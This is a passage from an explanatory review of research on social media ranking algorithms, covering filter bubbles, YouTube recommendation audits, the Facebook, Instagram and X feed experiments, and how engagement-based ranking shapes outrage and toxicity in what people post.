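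Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. For politics, at least, what kept people on the site differed from what they said they wanted. These participants were judging their own feeds, unlike those in Kim and colleagues' study.

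Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the same roughly twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and the feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's feed, and its readers were happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' opinions of each side were much the same as after reading Twitter's feed.

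Ranking by what people say they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that agrees with them more. By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and others found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour other groups they belong to. The extra agreement may also be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell a lot and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. Their feed also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have had few polite tweets from opponents to show.

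The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also had to think about every tweet, whereas most people scroll past many of them. They reported their feelings straight afterwards, so the audit can't show whether those feelings lasted. The audit may also understate the long-run effects of ranking, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and write the kind of post it ranks highly, and both habits make the chronological feed more like the ranked one.

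### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

Showing people more anger is different from showing them fewer points of view. Three terms for the second problem are easy to confuse. A filter bubble forms when software narrows what a person sees by recommending more of what they already like or agree with. An echo chamber comes from the company people choose. *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* explains that friends tend to hold similar opinions, so anyone who relies on them will keep hearing the same views. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations, each a little more extreme than the last.

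A vegan whose friends are all vegans is in an echo chamber, even if her feed is chronological. If an app stops showing her posts about meat because she never clicks on them, she is in a filter bubble too. If the app leads her from lentil recipes to videos praising arson attacks on farms, she has gone down a rabbit hole.

The best figures on echo chambers come from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what American adults saw there in the summer of 2020. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers counted a friend, page or group as like-minded if it leaned the same way. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. While 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, 23.1% got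 less than a quarter. People who used Facebook every day had nearly the same mix as everyone else.

Most people's feeds, then, leaned toward their own political views but still included others. Politics made up a median of only 6.9% of what people saw, and news made up 6.7%. Posts from like-minded friends were usually about other things, such as a birthday.

These figures combine users' choices with the algorithm's. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* separates the two by measuring which of the accounts people already followed the ranking promoted. For 51 far-left participants, the ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22%, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%. It may also have lowered the visibility of right-leaning accounts, but that estimate was too uncertain to tell. The ranking therefore added a filter bubble,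 probably a mild one, to the echo chamber these participants had created by choosing whom to follow.

### Automated viewers on YouTube

The best-known claim about rabbit holes concerns YouTube. In a 2018 newspaper article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described how videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to recommendations of white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

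Early tests had mixed results. One tracked nearly six million people who commented on political videos, and found that commenters on milder channels of the online right often moved on to "alt-right" ones. It could not establish whether recommendations or their own interests had led them there. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of this research, notes that most studies ignored personalisation and only two recent ones followed real users.

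In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) accounted for personalisation by training 100,000 automated accounts (sock puppets). Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded what YouTube offered on the homepage and followed a chain of twenty "up next" recommendations. They estimated a video's slant, from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), from the politics of the people who shared it on Twitter.

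The homepage results look like a partial filter bubble. For very-left accounts, the top recommendation was left-leaning 77% of the time and right-leaning about 16%. For very-right accounts, it was right-leaning 82% of the time and left-leaning about 8%.

Recommendations hardly drifted towards extremes. Over the chain of twenty videos, the average slant of the matching videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. However, the share of recommendations from conspiracy, white-identity and other problematic channels grew along the chain. It never exceeded 2.5%, yet more than 32% of accounts, and up to 40% of very-right ones, received at least one such recommendation. If just one video in fifty came from such a channel, independently of the others, about a third of twenty-video chains would contain at least one.

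Auditors disagree about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. One study had real people log in and click recommendations according to fixed instructions, and found that the recommended videos leaned to the centre-right whatever the person's politics. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 automated accounts and found a lean to the left. Audits differ in how they train their accounts and classify videos, so a small lean in either direction is weak evidence.

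### Why bots drift further than people

Studies of what people actually watch find even less sign of rabbit holes. Researchers who tracked the web browsing of large samples of Americans found that people often reached radical videos through links on other websites or from channels they had subscribed to. People who watched extreme content also did not watch more of it towards the end of long sessions guided by recommendations.

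In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) explain how an algorithm could lead bots to extreme videos without leading people there. They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right topics appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offered each user videos that similar users had watched, as many real systems do.

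They needed a baseline, and a chronological one makes no sense for YouTube. Instead they used what a person would watch if they chose from the whole catalogue according to how much they valued each video:

Baseline share of a topic = total value to the user of its videos ÷ total value to the user of all videos

If left-wing videos make up 25% of the total value to someone but 50% of what they watch, the recommender has amplified them.

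In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the recommender increasingly offered extreme videos to users who picked recommendations at random, as a bot does. For users who started with one far-right video, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. But when users chose according to their tastes, they never watched more extreme content than the baseline. Most users ignored such videos, so the recommender learned to offer fewer of them. The same would happen with any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry.

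The model shows that the two sets of findings are compatible, but not that its explanation for the difference is correct. Its users' tastes never change, so it also leaves out the most worrying possibility, that someone comes to like extreme videos because a recommender kept showing them.

A 2024 experiment imitated real behaviour more closely by giving bots the viewing histories of real people. If a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier extremism. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that a person who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* describes a shift in research since 2019 from blaming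 the algorithm to stressing what viewers want.

Timing may explain part of this shift. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 after criticism, and most of the careful tests came later, so they can't show that Tufekci was wrong about YouTube in 2018.

### Do narrower recommendations change opinions?

A platform that narrows what people see may not change what they think. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage.

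In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. All the recommendations came from YouTube's real network, but the researchers changed the mix. The "slanted" version offered three videos on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other side. The "balanced" version offered two of each. An average session lasted 23 minutes.

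The slanted mix raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered the liberal share of those that conservatives chose by 12. If people had picked at random, each share would have changed by about 12 points.

Liu and colleagues found that slanted recommendations hardly affected participants' opinions, which they scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Out of many comparisons, two showed a clear effect, both in the third experiment. Slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which tested the same issue on a different sample. The researchers also found no consistent effect on trust in the media or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political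 side and towards the other.

Moderates who began with a conservative video and got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The method could therefore detect a small change of opinion, which makes it less likely that a finding of no effect came from a weak test.

The fourth experiment tested the effect of rabbit holes, or sequences of increasingly extreme videos. YouTube's real recommendations didn't become more extreme from one video to the next, so the researchers built sequences that did. Participants couldn't choose what to watch, much like on an autoplay feed. Those who saw increasingly extreme videos ended up with the same opinions as those who saw videos that stayed equally extreme throughout.

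Half an hour on two familiar issues is a limited test of a process that critics say takes months. Nyhan and colleagues ran a three-month experiment on Facebook around the 2020 presidential election. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 volunteers.

| Share of content seen | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
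| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

People partly resisted the change. They became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw and less likely to engage with each post from the other side.

The researchers measured eight kinds of political attitude, including affective polarisation, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They found no effect in any subgroup, including people who had seen the most like-minded content beforehand. Meta, which owns Facebook, helped to run the study but had no power to block the results, and the academics took no money from it.

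One explanation is that little of Facebook is political. The changed feed had about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 6.9% of them were political, as in the median user's feed, that is only three or four posts, and people also get political information from television and friends. Opinions may be especially hard to shift during a bitter election. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content because they thought it unethical to add more, and cutting it after people have seen it for years may affect them less than first showing it to them did.

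### Heavy users, minors and short videos

An average close to zero can hide a small group whom recommendations affect strongly. Liu and colleagues say their samples could have missed such a group, even though they were among the largest that anyone can recruit for such long sessions. A small share of users on these platforms is also a large number of people. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so the fifth of them whose feeds were more than three-quarters like-minded would number about 48 million.

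The Twitter audit and the Facebook experiment included only adults, so they don't show what happens to teenagers, although rabbit holes are also part of the European Union's case against TikTok. None of the main studies covered short-video feeds, where the next video starts automatically and people choose much less of what they see.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, studied TikTok's recommendation feed during the last 27 weeks of the presidential campaign. They completed 323 week-long tests in New York, Texas and Georgia. In most tests, a new automated account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

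TikTok showed Republican and Democratic accounts mainly content that matched their side, but Republican accounts received about 11.5% more of it. Democratic accounts received more content from the other side, and most of that difference consisted of attacks on the Democratic Party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

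The recommendations also became more one-sided as the election approached. The researchers started new accounts every week, so this was not a rabbit hole in which a single viewer is drawn further in. Within each test, the amount of political content jumped after the day of training and then declined, but stayed above the level for untrained accounts.

Ibrahim and colleagues could not explain the Republican lean by the videos' likes, comments, views or follower counts. But TikTok ranks videos using predictions about each viewer that outsiders can't see, so engagement may still explain the lean, as may the supply of videos. The researchers could classify only the roughly one in four recommendations that had an English transcript.

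*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that recommendations starting from videos about Taiwan's election or the South China Sea turned to entertainment almost at once. This is hard to reconcile with a political rabbit hole, though a feed that replaces news with entertainment may narrow what people see in another way.

Audit results can depend on how the auditors set up their accounts. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos didn't get a noticeably political feed, so the researchers had to train them differently. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports that earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, while its own method works on the phone app.

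The choice of average can matter just as much. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) discusses an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which pro-Palestinian videos had a mean view count nearly five times that of pro-Israeli ones, but the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer views than the median pro-Israeli one. A few very popular videos had pulled up the pro-Palestinian mean.

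## What happens to political opinions when the algorithm is switched on or off

Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded posts down people's Facebook feeds but left the rest of the ranking in place. Other researchers have replaced the whole ranked feed with a chronological one, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023. On Facebook and Instagram, political attitudes did not measurably change. On X, people who started using the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but people who gave it up did not become less conservative.

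### Feelings, loyalties and opinions

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each party from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). A person's score is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other, so a Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 30 scores 45. The average American score roughly doubled between 1978 and 2020, mostly because feelings about the other party grew colder.

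Partisanship, a person's attachment to a party, can stay the same while their opinions on issues change. A Democrat could decide that immigration is the country's most urgent problem, yet still call herself a Democrat and rate both parties as she did before. Researchers also measure issue polarisation, the distance between the two sides' opinions. If everyone moved equally far to the right, issue polarisation would stay the same.

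### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the chronological feed during the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta as Nyhan's experiment. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A random group on each platform got a chronological feed from late September to late December, while the rest kept the ranked one. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce affective and issue polarisation, but also to leave people less informed about the campaign and less politically active, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

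The feed changed a great deal. The table uses figures from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The changes are relative, so content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%.

| Content | Share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
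|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or reported turnout on either platform. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so inadequate sample size does not explain the result.

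The chronological feed contained less incivility, which might improve people's feelings towards the other side, but more political and untrustworthy content, which might worsen them. An overall effect near zero could mean that these changes had no effect, or that their effects cancelled out.

A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months. Political news in their feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. The users clicked and reacted less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. They also knew less about the news, probably because most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and much of it comes from reliable outlets.

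Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. Possible reasons are that three months was too short, that people had already been using these platforms for years, and that they also get political information elsewhere. The participants were also unusual. They used Facebook much more than the average American user, and Iyer reports that only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

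### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the ranked feed in this comparison differed from Facebook's usual one, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November, and stayed low until early March.

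This could change one of the main results reported by Guess and colleagues, that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content instead of 2.6%, which is about 22% less than the chronological feed. The real correction could be smaller, because the period after election day covers just over half of the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false election claims in those weeks may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

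Bagchi and colleagues did not measure political attitudes, so their criticism bears less directly on them. But if the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, they also gave it some of whatever benefits a chronological feed might bring. The experiment shows that replacing an unusually cautious ranked feed with a chronological one didn't change attitudes in late 2020, but it is weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month.

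Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The editor in chief of *Science*, which published the paper, thought it didn't need a correction but that readers should know about the concerns.

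The dispute then turned to whether the researchers had been independent of Meta. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected the charge that academics on the project had let Meta control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's official outside observer, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Even complete independence would not have solved the problem Bagchi and colleagues raised, since a platform that changes its ranking partway through a study can mislead any team.

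### X in 2023

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without the platform's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X users could choose between a chronological "Following" tab and a ranked "For you" tab, which also adds posts from accounts they don't follow. The researchers could therefore pay people to use one or the other.

The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, participants answered a first survey. The study then randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds and offered them $2.50 to keep to it and return for a second survey. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the second survey. About 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. In browser data from a smaller group, the figure was 89%.

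Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment to either feed therefore produced four groups. The two that began on the chronological feed had about 600 people each, and the other two had nearly 1,900 each.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
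|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, it moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the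 right, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.04 to 0.21.

Switching the algorithm off moved none of these opinions by more than about one point, and chance could easily explain differences that small. Neither switching it on nor switching it off detectably affected partisanship, affective polarisation or well-being.

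The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Very few Democrats initially thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, so they had little room to move left on that question.

### Accounts that stay in the feed

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to label the posts.

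| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranking only slightly favoured conservative posts. Both feeds still contained about twice as much liberal content as conservative content, in a sample with about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Among Republicans and independents, whose opinions moved most, the conservative share of political posts rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. So small a change in the balance between left and right is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The feeds differed much more in whose posts they showed. The ranked feed had less than half as many posts from news organisations and more from political activists,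 especially those on the user's own side. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people start following while the algorithm is on. The algorithm shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, including those of conservative activists, and some people then follow these accounts. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

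There is evidence for each step. About 2,400 participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased the number of conservative activists they followed by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not increase the number of liberal accounts or news outlets. It also raised conservative accounts' share of the posts that appeared, or would have appeared, in their chronological tab by 9 percentage points (60%), compared with the group that stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

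This explains how the content can persist, but the experiment did not test whether the opinions do. Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026) describes the effects as "shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed", but no group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers inferred persistence from the accounts people had begun to follow and from long-standing users of the ranked feed, who kept their views when they left it.

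Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks are enough to shift opinions. In the first table, new users of the ranked feed gave almost the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along, so the effect may come quickly and then level off. The comparison is only suggestive, because people who choose the chronological feed are slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news than those who don't.

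### Do the results conflict?

The two projects agree where they can be compared. On Facebook, Instagram and X, taking the ranked feed away from people who were used to it didn't change their political attitudes. The 2020 experiments had no group like the X users who switched the algorithm on, so they can't show how Facebook's ranking affects someone new to it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also considers the findings complementary rather than contradictory.

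If people keep following the accounts an algorithm introduced them to, leaving a platform should have more effect than changing the feed, because leaving also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues see some support for this in experiments in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook. In 2018, deactivation lowered an index of political polarisation but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. In 2020, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation also removes friends, groups and advertisements, so this is weak evidence for the role of followed accounts in particular.

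Another possible reason for the asymmetry is that the people who had the algorithm switched on differed from those who had it switched off. Someone who had deliberately chosen the chronological tab might react differently to the same posts. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two samples to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but reweighting can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

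Chance is a more plausible explanation for the result than the paper's confident title suggests. Opinions were similar in three of the four groups, and the finding depends on the fourth, the roughly 600 people who stayed on the chronological feed, being less conservative than the rest. Most of the individual results would have narrowly failed a slightly stricter significance test. The combined index provides stronger evidence, because a difference that large would arise only about four times in a thousand if the algorithm had no effect. Switching the algorithm off had no apparent effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this, because those groups were three times as large and should have revealed an effect of the same size. Even so, independently repeating the switch-on experiment would be more useful than any further analysis of the existing data.

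The same experiment might also give different results on different platforms. Politics made up about half of what participants saw on X, but only 13.5% on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. X's algorithm also showed people more politics than the chronological feed did, whereas Facebook's showed them less, so there is little reason to expect that switching on Facebook's algorithm would have the same effect as switching on X's.

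Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, and Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on an owner's preferences. But the experiment provides no evidence that anyone tilted the ranking on purpose. In 2020, under different owners, Twitter's algorithm already favoured the mainstream right in most of the countries studied. Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promotes whatever draws engagement, which was conservative content in this setting but might be left-wing content in another country. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán adds that X changes its algorithm constantly, so the results could be different today.

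The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Neither project found an effect on affective polarisation, but the X experiment found effects on policy priorities and on opinions about events in the news. The 2020 team concentrated on polarisation, knowledge and participation, where a uniform shift to the right would not necessarily show up. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

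The experiments' length alone can't explain their different results, because the seven-week one found an effect and the three-month ones didn't. All of them were short compared with the decades over which American affective polarisation grew. But *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that affective polarisation did change in a short time when researchers directly moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many other things along with the amount of hostility people see.

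### One person's feed or everyone's

Like the platforms' own long-running tests, these experiments left most people's feeds unchanged. Iyer notes that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, so the algorithm still affected them indirectly. Milli and colleagues point out that such experiments also miss any effect that ranking has on attitudes by changing what people post.

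*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026) tries to estimate the effect on a whole debate. Its analysis suggests that a chronological feed would consistently make the debate on a platform less segregated into separate camps. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding on affective polarisation, since people from different camps could encounter each other more without liking each other any better. But the estimate doesn't come from an experiment that gave everyone a new feed. The analysis also finds that the chronological feed increases engagement in about a third of the months it covers, which is a reason for caution because people without the ranked feed consistently used the platform less in the platforms' own long-running experiments.

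## How ranking changes what people post and how they see each other

The experiments described so far changed too few feeds to give people much reason to post differently. Suppose a senator with 100,000 followers gets most of her shares by attacking the other party, and researchers halve the number of attacks in the feeds of 1,000 of those followers. Her attacks lose about 0.5% of their audience, and she carries on without noticing. If the platform made the same change to everyone's feed, her attacks would lose half their audience and she might try something else. Her rivals, newspapers and ordinary users might also change what they post.

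In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their six-month experiment with 9,386 social media users measured only the direct effect of seeing different posts. They expect the effects on creators and other users to reinforce this direct effect, though writers might also learn to get hostile posts past a new ranking. To measure the total effect, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole countries, or of communities with few outside contacts, and compare them with others. Without such a comparison, the evidence on collective effects is less direct.

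### Which posts people share

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to either political side, including the names of well-known politicians. People shared posts about the author's opponents about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Each extra word about opponents raised the odds of a share by an average of 67% (35–57% for news outlets and 65–180% for politicians). Words about opponents predicted sharing much better than negative words did and also drew many more "angry" reactions on Facebook.

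These are correlations, and outlets may mention opponents most when there is important news about them. Shares also depend on how many people the ranking shows a post to, as PsyPost's *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* points out. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to get beyond correlation by analysing 43,932 headlines, and found that negativity and references to group identity each add to a headline's appeal.

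Solidarity with one's own side can drive engagement, as hostility can. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, found this effect of solidarity after crises in the 2024 presidential campaign. A ranking based on shares may therefore reward different emotions at different times.

### What likes teach people to write

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether such rewards change how people write. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and the rest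 about an airline that had a passenger dragged off a plane.

When a Twitter user's outrage earned twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This held after the researchers adjusted for how much the person tweeted, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets. The effect was weaker for people with a longer history on Twitter, who may already have learned what earns likes. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, rewarding outrage also produced more of it.

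People also adjusted to those around them. Whatever their own politics, they expressed more outrage in ideologically extreme networks, where likes influenced them less. Changing the rewards for one person may therefore do little if everyone around them stays angry.

An increase of 2–3% is small, although it could add up over many users and days. The study also didn't vary the ranking, so it is relevant here only if ranking a post higher can bring it more likes by letting more people see it. This is plausible, but Brady and colleagues did not test it.

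### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The new formula gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers and small pages, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026). Facebook said the aim was to bring people closer together. Rathje and colleagues suspect the change also helped hostile posts about political opponents.

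In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked company documents, that European political parties had told Facebook the change was pushing them towards negative posts. One Polish party's team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output. The head of the news site BuzzFeed had also complained to Facebook that the site's most divisive articles were the ones that spread.

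These complaints describe professional writers adapting to a ranking, an effect that an experiment on viewers cannot detect. But politicians and publishers have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own choices, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. Better evidence would compare what the same parties posted on Facebook and elsewhere before and after the change. Facebook eventually reversed part of the change for politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

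### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) give experimental evidence that what people read affects how they write. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, it only recorded what participants saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. The extension treated a post or comment as toxic if software predicted that more than 30% of people would call it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen, and the text they still saw was on average 73% less toxic than what the control group saw.

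| Effect of hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | −1.3 minutes (−9.2%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−6.8%) |
| Advertisements offered | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

A company that removes toxic posts may therefore lose some engagement, and with it advertising revenue. It may also lose users to its rivals. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, such as Reddit, almost as much time as they cut from Facebook and YouTube together.

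The last row matters most for public discourse because it shows that participants' own posts became less toxic, even though the extension never hid what they wrote. They rated examples of toxic posts much as the control group did, so there is no sign that their standards had changed. They may have posted less toxic content because they saw fewer insults to reply to.

This effect could compound if everyone's feed changed. In the experiment, the toxicity of people's own posts fell by 3–4% for every 10% fall in the toxicity of what they read. Suppose a new ranking makes everyone's feed 10% less toxic. At the higher rate, people would then write posts that are 4% less toxic, which would make feeds another 4% less toxic and improve the next posts by 1.6%, and so on. Feed toxicity would fall by about 17% in total, but an experiment on a few users would capture only the first 10%. This calculation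 assumes that ordinary users write everything in the feed and always respond in proportion. The estimates are also imprecise, especially for Facebook, where the standard error is more than half the size of the effect.

People may partly resist changes to what their feeds show them. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment with Hindi-language users, replaced personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts for a month. Users saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they shared a larger proportion of the ones they still saw. Those who had previously seen the least toxic content saw slightly more of it. Total time online fell by 35%, so the random feed was much less attractive.

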